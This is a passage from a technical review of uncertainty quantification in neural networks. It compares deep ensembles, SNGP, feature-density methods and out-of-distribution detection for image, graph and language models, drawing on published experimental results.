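In the DUQ experiments, an ensemble gave the same result on two moons. But both problems have only two input dimensions, and the training data constrain the slopes in both dimensions, so the ensemble members can't differ much. Ensembles did better on other problems. In Mukhoti and colleagues' one-dimensional problem, five networks disagreed in a gap between groups of training points, and in van Amersfoort and colleagues' regression problem, the ensemble kept some uncertainty in such a gap.

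The evidence from photographs is mixed. Averaging ten ordinary networks raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN by only 0.001 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, while averaging five raised it by 0.033 in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. An ensemble can share its members' overconfidence, but these results don't establish how often it does so on real inputs.

### When the members stop disagreeing

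Disagreement can also fade for reasons unrelated to distance. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes what happens when the members of an ensemble are themselves ensembles. Take four networks that give class A the probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits. Now pair each confident yes with a confident no. Both pairs average 0.5, so the mutual information between the pairs is zero, although the four networks disagree as much as before. In general,

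$$\mathrm{MI}_{\text{all networks}} = \mathrm{MI}_{\text{between groups}} + \mathrm{MI}_{\text{within groups}}$$

and as the groups grow, their averages converge and the first term on the right goes to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. It differs from feature collapse, since it concerns predictions and also occurs in random forests, which have no learned features.

Kirsch trained ten groups of small networks on a sine curve with four training points. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, the disagreement between them vanished, even between the training points. Kirsch also divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As these groups grew, the mutual information on SVHN images shrank and AUROC slowly declined. Some of the decline in AUROC may come from having fewer predictions to compare, since the number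 of groups fell as their size rose. The sine experiment doesn't have this problem because the number of groups stayed at ten.

Few people build ensembles of ensembles, but Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, because each layer averages over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then underestimate epistemic uncertainty. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small fully connected networks on MNIST and increased their width. Accuracy barely changed, while mutual information fell on the digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers.

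However, the AUROC for telling digits from clothing improved slightly with width. The disagreement shrank on all inputs but still ranked them in the same order, so a user could still rank inputs by it, but would miss unfamiliar ones by applying a threshold set on a narrower model. Kirsch cites an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 did become much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

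Kirsch also relates the effect to neural tangent kernel theory, but describes the connection as speculative. In that theory, infinitely wide networks reach the same function from every random start only if their initial outputs are zero or negligible. With ordinary random starts, the trained functions still vary randomly away from the training data, so the theory does not by itself predict that disagreement disappears.

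A clearer failure occurs in graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as points in a road network. Each layer updates a node using its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) begins with a benchmark in which a model uses the traffic speed at some points in a road network to predict it at the others. The paper's baseline predicted the same mean and variance everywhere.

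| Method | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline, but it was so overconfident that its NLL was much worse. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at the points with known speeds. The Gaussian process became less certain away from those points, as a distance-aware model should. The comparison favours the Gaussian process because traffic speed varies smoothly along roads and the dataset has no other informative features for a neural network to learn from.

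On the other datasets, the ensembles beat the constant baseline but gained little over one network. Vieira and colleagues measured how much more probability an ensemble gives to the true answers than a single network does. The gain was about 20% in earlier computer vision studies, but on graphs it was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with one dataset reaching roughly 14%. When they combined the ensemble's mean prediction with the variance of a single member, the NLL on two of the three regression datasets hardly changed. Most of the gain there came from better predictions, and hardly any from the members' disagreement. Under distribution shift, the gain stayed below 3%. The members made nearly the same predictions, although their weights differed enough that averaging them into one network generally hurt performance.

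Vieira and colleagues explain this by the smoothness of the predictions. A graph network tends to give neighbouring nodes similar values. If all members also fit the labelled nodes, the differences between members must be near zero at those nodes and can grow only gradually away from them. When the fit is exact, their bound on the total epistemic variance over all nodes is

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

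$\rho$ limits how much the predictions vary between neighbours on average, measured by the sum of squared differences over the edges. $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest such variation that fits the labels, and $\lambda$ is smaller when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. If the numerator is 0.02, one unlabelled node between two labelled ones has $\lambda = 2$ and a variance of at most 0.01. A chain of nine unlabelled nodes between two labelled ones has $\lambda = 0.098$, and its total variance can reach 0.20. The bound allows the ensemble members to disagree more farther from the labels but does not make them disagree, which is consistent with the ensemble's low uncertainty on the road network.

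### What each part of SNGP contributes

SNGP is meant to repair overconfidence by combining a Gaussian process output layer with spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues trained networks with each part alone, using the same Wide ResNet:

| Network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-100 against SVHN, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.153 | 0.799 | 0.258 |
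| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.268 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.100 | 0.835 | 0.059 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.099 | 0.846 | 0.060 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the Gaussian process output layer. Spectral normalization alone changed nothing, as expected, since a linear output layer does not use distance even when the features preserve it. Adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process layer also made little difference. It lowered one AUROC by 0.004 and raised the other by 0.011, but the second score varied between runs by about 0.02. On corrupted ImageNet images, the ECE was 0.049 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.045 with both.

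One possible explanation is that a Wide ResNet's residual connections already preserve enough distance without a constraint on the weights. Another is that the Gaussian process layer helps mostly because it limits the size of the logits and has an amplitude that Liu and colleagues tuned on held-out data. Either way, the image results give little support to the claim that spectral normalization is necessary.

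Spectral normalization mattered more for text, where the full design had its strongest results. On CLINC, BERT's AUROC for requests outside the 150 known categories was 0.897 without either part, 0.922 with spectral normalization, 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.969 with both. The Gaussian process layer alone raised ECE from 0.024 to 0.075, but both parts together lowered it to 0.014.

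On the bacterial DNA sequences, each part also helped, and combining them worked best. Spectral normalization alone reduced ECE from 0.049 to 0.025. Because this network had no residual connections, the constraint probably acted as an ordinary regularizer, reducing overfitting.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues changed the architecture as well as the constraint in the DUE experiments, so SV-DKL's drop in AUROC from 0.959 to 0.498 is weaker evidence for the constraint than its size suggests. Testing a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization would have shown which change mattered, and SNGP's results suggest that it might have done nearly as well as one with it. DDU's loss to an ensemble on ImageNet-O with a VGG-16 is limited as evidence for the same reason.

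### Where a constraint can do harm

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied the constraint more systematically. They tested two single-pass methods, DUE and NatPN. NatPN is a successor to Posterior Networks and also derives its uncertainty from feature density. They first trained each feature extractor as an ordinary classifier, then trained it further together with the new output layer. For each method, they compared an unconstrained network, one with residual connections, and one with both residual connections and a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

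The bi-Lipschitz constraint reduced feature collapse in toy problems, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraint improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of medical images. It also made the networks less accurate under distribution shift, for example when they were trained on ordinary MNIST digits and tested on coloured ones.

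Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the constraint forces the network to keep features that are irrelevant to the task, in this case colour. For example, in a Gaussian process layer with a length scale of 1, a test digit that lies 0.5 units from a training digit in shape has a kernel value of 0.88 with that digit. If its colour adds 3 units in a separate direction, the kernel value falls to 0.01. The logits shrink by a factor of about 90, and the model becomes uncertain about a digit that it could have classified.

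In this example, a change in colour alone would not change the predicted class, because it shrinks every logit equally if the prior mean is zero. For accuracy to fall as well, the network must mix colour with shape in its features. The trade-off remains in either case because, as with DUQ's gradient penalty, the training data do not indicate whether an unusual value should trigger a warning.

They also tried adding a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to recover the input from its features. It helped slightly on MNIST but not on harder tasks, and some features still collapsed completely. Postels and colleagues had likewise found that stronger constraints did not reliably improve uncertainty, but they used a plain network, so their result is weak evidence about SNGP and DDU.

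The quality of the features made a larger difference than the constraint. Charpentier and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 after different kinds of pretraining and averaged the detection scores over five unfamiliar datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Pretraining data | DUE, accuracy | DUE, detection | NatPN, accuracy | NatPN, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 80.0 | 78.5% | 85.8 |
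| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 63.9% | 72.4 | 67.3% | 78.5 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 81.7 | 76.3% | 76.9 |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 90.2 | 84.2% | 89.1 |

ImageNet pretraining raised DUE's detection score by about 10 points. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the images in STL10, one of the unfamiliar datasets, come from ImageNet and the network may have already seen some of them. Pretraining on a small part of CIFAR-100 was worse than no pretraining at all.

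Several details of training also mattered. Both methods improved when the feature extractor and the output layer had separate learning rates. Training the two parts jointly gave better results on most measures than freezing the pretrained extractor. More feature dimensions improved accuracy, but too many made training numerically unstable and worsened detection. The choice of kernel for DUE had little effect. The main comparisons don't include an ensemble, so they don't show whether the improved single-pass methods would beat one.

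### Reading features from an earlier layer

If collapse happens gradually through a network, one can look for a layer where it has not yet happened. In 2018, Lee and colleagues combined Mahalanobis scores from many layers. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) instead choose a suitable layer, or sometimes two neighbouring ones, from an already trained network. They fit a density and a new classifier to that layer's features, without spectral normalization or retraining the network.

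Their choice of layer relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. The features of each class draw together around their mean, and the class means spread out evenly. Jimenez and Katzfuss measure the first part of this at every layer $l$ with the ratio

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W^l)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^l)}$$

where $\Sigma_W^l$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_T^l$ is their covariance around the overall mean, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances. They treat a layer as collapsed if the ratio is below 0.2. They also measure how accurately each layer can classify validation images by assigning them to the nearest class mean. Among the layers that have not collapsed, they select the most accurate. They then compress its features, because early layers of an image network can have very many.

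In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some layers before that point classified nearly as well as the last one. Jimenez and Katzfuss conclude that using a suitable earlier layer can replace spectral normalization.

The ratio measures feature collapse only indirectly, because it depends entirely on the training data. For example, suppose two round classes have means $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and a variance of 1 in each direction, and a layer keeps only the horizontal coordinate. The variance of that coordinate is 1 within a class and 2 overall, so NC1 is 0.5, which does not indicate collapse. But the layer gives the point $(1, 50)$, which is far from both classes, the same feature as the centre of one class.

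Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated DDU's test with Dirty-MNIST as the training data and Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar set. They used feature density to detect the clothing pictures and predictive entropy to separate ambiguous digits from clear ones:

| Network | Clothing against digits, AUROC | Ambiguous against clear digits, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
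| ResNet-18 with earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 with earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The ResNet-18 detected the clothing equally well with and without spectral normalization, and the score for ambiguous digits was lower with it. The VGG-16 had some trouble with its final features, but using features from an earlier layer removed the problem without retraining. This is direct evidence that the network lost useful information in its later layers, and it weakens the case for requiring residual connections.

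But digits and clothing are easy to tell apart, and the ordinary ResNet-18 left almost no room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss tested a Wide ResNet only on familiar images in their main experiments. Using an earlier layer reduced ECE from 0.023 to 0.005 and lowered accuracy slightly, from 96.0% to 95.8%. Part of that gain is probably possible without a new layer, since Mukhoti and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.009 for an ordinary Wide ResNet with temperature scaling. Near-OOD images would provide a better test of feature collapse.

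### Averaging several distance-aware networks

If one distance-aware network captured everything that an ensemble does, averaging several of them would bring little. Liu and colleagues tested this by training ten SNGP networks from different random starts. The table combines calibration on corrupted images with AUROC on the four detection tests:

| Model | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
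|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Ten ordinary networks | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| One SNGP network | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ten SNGP networks | 0.042 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

Averaging and distance awareness help with different inputs. In the two near-OOD tests, averaging ordinary networks raised AUROC by about 0.02, while SNGP alone raised it by 0.009 or less. On SVHN, SNGP brought the larger gain. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks had the best score in three of the four tests. In the fourth, a single SNGP network scored 0.008 higher, well within the variation between runs.

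An ensemble of ten SNGP networks also had less than half the calibration error of either the ordinary ensemble or a single SNGP network. Some of this gain may come from the kernel amplitude, which Liu and colleagues set separately for ensembles. Spectral normalization again contributed little. Ten networks with only the Gaussian process layer had an ECE of 0.041 and an AUROC of 0.970 against SVHN, both slightly better than ten full SNGP networks. On CIFAR-100, the full SNGP ensemble scored slightly higher against SVHN, 0.838 compared with 0.828.

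Averaging did not always improve calibration. On CIFAR-100-C, averaging ten SNGP networks gave an ECE of 0.064, compared with 0.060 for one network. On the DNA sequences, averaging improved accuracy and NLL but raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.049, compared with 0.014 for an ordinary ensemble. Underconfidence is the likely cause, as it was on clean ImageNet images. MC dropout similarly raised SNGP's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images, from 0.030 to 0.128. These results are a reason to recalibrate the average when combining these methods.

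Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGP networks wherever resources permit. Such an ensemble loses the compute advantage of a single network. At the speeds they measured on CIFAR-10, ten SNGP networks run one after another would need about 63 ms per image, compared with 38 ms for ten ordinary networks. But SNGP is still a useful component for teams that already have the compute for an ensemble.

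Kirsch did the opposite and extracted an ensemble from a single ordinary network. Kirsch took one wide network trained on MNIST and learned ten masks that each switch off a different part of its weights, rewarding masks that classified well and differed from one another. The ten masked networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks. However, their predictive entropy was worse at detecting pictures of clothing than the original network's softmax entropy.

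Kirsch turned pretrained image classifiers into ensembles by removing the final step that averages over regions of the image and treating each region's prediction as an ensemble member. This needs only one pass through the network. With a grid of 49 regions, ensembles extracted from ResNet models ranked images from a harder ImageNet test set by uncertainty better than softmax entropy did, judged by accuracy and NLL, but their calibration error was worse. After temperature scaling, the ensembles were better only among the least uncertain images, although their calibration error was now lower.

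## Pretrained transformers and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained from scratch on one fairly small dataset. Many teams now start from a large network that someone else has already trained on a broad collection of images or text. They either freeze it or fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for their own task.

A deep ensemble in the original sense is expensive for pretrained transformers because every member would need its own pretraining run. The affordable version fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained network, which start from identical weights except in the new output layer. Single-pass methods are also limited, because a team that downloads a network can't choose its architecture and can add a constraint only during fine-tuning. Distance from the training data also becomes ambiguous. The team can measure distance from its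 own fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data are usually enormous and often unpublished.

### Attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Many of these networks are transformers, which represent a text as one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Their self-attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, using weights from a softmax of dot products between vectors. These layers have residual connections around them, so SNGP's distance guarantee would apply if every branch had a Lipschitz constant below 1.

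*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant at all. The simplest case has tokens that are single numbers and learned weights that all equal 1:

$$f_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i x_k}}$$

If $x_i = 0$, token $i$ gives every token equal weight, and the derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $1/N$ plus the variance of the $N$ token values. For three tokens with values 0, $c$ and $-c$, the derivative is 1 if $c = 1$, 67 if $c = 10$ and 6,667 if $c = 100$. The learned weights are the same in all three cases, so spectral normalization, which only rescales weights, can't prevent this growth.

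Attention has a Lipschitz constant within any bounded region. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs. Transformers keep their token vectors in a bounded region with layer normalization, which rescales each vector. But the constant there can still be far above 1, in which case the residual connection no longer guarantees a lower bound on distances. Layer normalization can also merge different vectors by itself, because it gives a vector and its double practically the same output.

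### SNGP on BERT

Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization, with a bound of 0.95, only to the dense layer just before BERT's output layer. They left the attention layers unconstrained because they judged that BERT's pretrained features already preserved distances well and that more regularization might harm its predictions. They attribute the distance preservation to the pretraining task, in which the network fills in missing words. This task presumably rewards the network for keeping details that a classifier could drop.

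Their test was the detection of unfamiliar requests on CLINC, which has 150 training sentences per category. The ensembles had ten members, and the numbers are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 96.5% | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.922 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.941 | 0.831 |
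| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| MC dropout | 96.1% | 0.938 | 0.799 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 97.4% | 0.973 | 0.910 |

SNGP's AUROC is 0.005 higher than the deep ensemble's, a difference of about half the variation between runs, so the two are level on detection. The ensemble made about a quarter fewer errors on familiar requests, but this is still one of SNGP's best results because a single network matched an ensemble of ten on detection.

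However, the result doesn't support the theory about feature collapse. The normalized layer has no residual connection, so normalization can't stop it from merging inputs. Spectral normalization may have helped by reducing overfitting, as it probably did on the DNA sequences.

I would not rely on the NLL figures from this experiment. The ordinary network's NLL was 3.56, but it misclassified only 3.5% of familiar requests. If those errors accounted for all of the NLL, their average loss would be about 100, which means a probability of about $e^{-100}$ for the right label. The figure probably includes the unfamiliar requests, which have no right label, or is not an average per example.

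### Plex: adding both ideas to larger models

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested additions to larger pretrained transformers on 40 datasets. The tasks included calibration, detection of unfamiliar classes, accuracy under distribution shift and learning from a few examples. The vision models had 22 to 325 million parameters, and the language models, based on T5, had 77 to 880 million.

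They combined BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, with a new output layer. They used BatchEnsemble only in some of the later layers, so each input goes through the earlier layers once and the extra computation stays small. The output layer was either SNGP's Gaussian process layer or a heteroscedastic layer, which models label noise that varies from input to input. They did not constrain the feature extractor, so the Gaussian process layer measures distance in whatever features the pretrained network provides.

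Tran and colleagues ranked the variants on 139 vision metrics and 54 language metrics. Every addition ranked above the plain network on average. On language tasks, the best combination was BatchEnsemble with the distance-aware Gaussian process layer. On vision tasks, it was BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer instead.

Even for language, the Gaussian process layer added little to BatchEnsemble. On two of the three language tasks, inferring whether one sentence follows from another and recognizing users' requests, BatchEnsemble beat a full deep ensemble with or without the layer, and did slightly better with it. On the third task, detecting toxic comments, MC dropout was best.

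Tran and colleagues also tested on ImageNet whether each addition has to be present during pretraining. The Gaussian process layer worked about as well when they added it only for fine-tuning. BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble did better when present in both stages. Copies of one pretrained network probably stay more alike than networks pretrained separately. A team that downloads one pretrained network can therefore get most of the benefit of a distance-aware output layer but only part of the benefit of an ensemble.

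Moving up one model size took about four times the compute, and the larger single model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. A team with a fixed budget may do better to train a larger network before considering an ensemble.

The loss on held-out pretraining images also predicted how well the vision models detected unfamiliar classes, with a correlation of 0.99. The models differed greatly in size and pretraining data, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Still, the result agrees with Charpentier and colleagues' finding that better features matter more than stronger constraints. Calibration depended much less on the pretraining loss. In the language tests, the uncertainty method affected calibration more than model size did, and a medium-sized Plex model was better calibrated on average than a large plain one.

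### Detecting unfamiliar text

A language model that writes text has no fixed set of classes, so the distance scores must be adapted. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used transformers with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They averaged the encoder's final hidden states over the input tokens and the decoder's over the output tokens, giving one vector for the input and one for the output. They fitted one Gaussian to the training input vectors and another to the training output vectors, and scored new texts by Mahalanobis distance.

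They also adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance by fitting its second, broader Gaussian to general web text instead of all the training data. The score then measures whether a text is closer to the training domain than to ordinary text. This loses some of the appeal of distance methods because it requires examples from outside the training domain, but the same web text can be used for any kind of unfamiliar text.

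In the summarization test, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model on BBC articles and tried to detect texts from other sources. The baseline was perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability. The AUROC results were:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
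| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of them than in its summaries of BBC articles. This can happen through a common failure in which the model's whole summary of a CNN article is "All images are copyrighted". The distance scores were much better on every dataset. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of text apart did even better on the news articles, but it separated similar sources from very different ones less clearly.

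In the translation test, none of the scores reliably identified legal texts as unfamiliar, with AUROC between 0.36 and 0.51. The experiment counted these texts as unfamiliar, but they shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them well, so rejecting them would have gained little.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false answers

A user of a language model usually wants to know whether its answer is wrong, which may have little to do with whether the input is unfamiliar. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, both the question and the answer consist of ordinary words in a common arrangement, so there is no reason to expect unusual hidden states.

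Ren and colleagues' results show this difference. Paid workers rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and Ren and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well each score's ranking matched those ratings. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that a score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so a random ranking gets about 0.

| Score | BBC articles only | Four sources together |
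|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| All three in a linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |

On familiar articles, distance gave almost no information about the quality of a summary. It became useful when the test mixed BBC articles with CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and dialogues, probably because the model summarized some sources worse than others and distance identifies the source. Perplexity was less informative on unfamiliar text, and its $\tau$ fell to 0.068 on dialogues alone. Combining distance and perplexity worked best on the mixture. Ren and colleagues compare this to Mukhoti and colleagues' use of softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs and feature density for unfamiliar ones.

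### Token-level scores in chat-sized models

General-purpose language models make the problem harder because they train on such broad data that few questions are clearly unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) applied density scores to hidden states averaged over a whole answer. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report that density scores did much worse than trivial baselines in that benchmark. In their own tests on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), whole-answer scores mostly ranked answers no better than chance.

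The first of their two changes is to compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each token's hidden state and then average over the tokens. Averaging the hidden states first can hide unusual tokens. For example, an answer might have two tokens with features of 4 and −4 under a fitted Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average is 0, so the whole answer seems perfectly typical, but the token-level score is 16.

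Second, they fit the Gaussian only to answers that are correct or good enough, so the score measures distance from good answers instead of from the training data. This consistently improved the results, most of all on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The full method computes a relative version of this score at every layer, then trains a linear regression on the scores to predict answer quality. It still uses density scores, but much of its information about correctness comes from labels. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a covariance matrix takes 67 MB of memory per layer, or about 2.1 GB for 32 layers, and the relative version needs twice that.

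Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the method with scores that use sampling. Semantic entropy draws several answers from the model, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. If the model answers "Sydney" every time, the semantic entropy is zero. SAR also samples answers, but gives more weight to the words that matter most for the meaning. Both scores sample from one network, so neither is a deep ensemble.

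Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 for a random one. The results for Llama on five kinds of question were:

| Score | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Reading (CoQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Exams (MMLU) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.687 | 0.450 | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.277 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.669 | 0.416 | 0.424 | 0.220 | 0.171 |
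| SAR | 0.710 | 0.465 | 0.455 | 0.284 | 0.105 |
| Density regression | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.606 | 0.504 | 0.251 |
| Density regression with answer probability | 0.702 | 0.419 | 0.642 | 0.816 | 0.353 |

The density regression was weakest on trivia and reading questions, where the model's probability for its own answer was a much better guide. Adding the density scores to that probability changed little on trivia and made the ranking slightly worse on reading questions. On maths and exam questions, the density scores helped a lot. The exam questions cover many subjects, and the scores may help there because the hidden states show each question's subject, so the regression can learn where the model tends to fail.

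The density method also needs far less computation than sampling. It added 5% to 8% to the time for an ordinary answer, while drawing five samples added 315% to 700%.

However, the method needs labelled answers from a similar task. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on every dataset except the one they tested, the ratio for the combination with answer probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, below the 0.277 of answer probability alone. A second way of combining the scores, which they call HUQ, did better. On TruthfulQA and the medical questions, its ratios were within 0.01 of those for answer probability, so the density part probably contributed almost nothing there. The density part did help on the exam questions, where HUQ's ratio was 0.770, compared with 0.405 for answer probability. HUQ reached only 0.609 when its training data included exam questions, so its results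 seem to depend strongly on how it weights the two scores.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because they lacked the compute for larger ones. Their results may not hold for the much larger models now in use.
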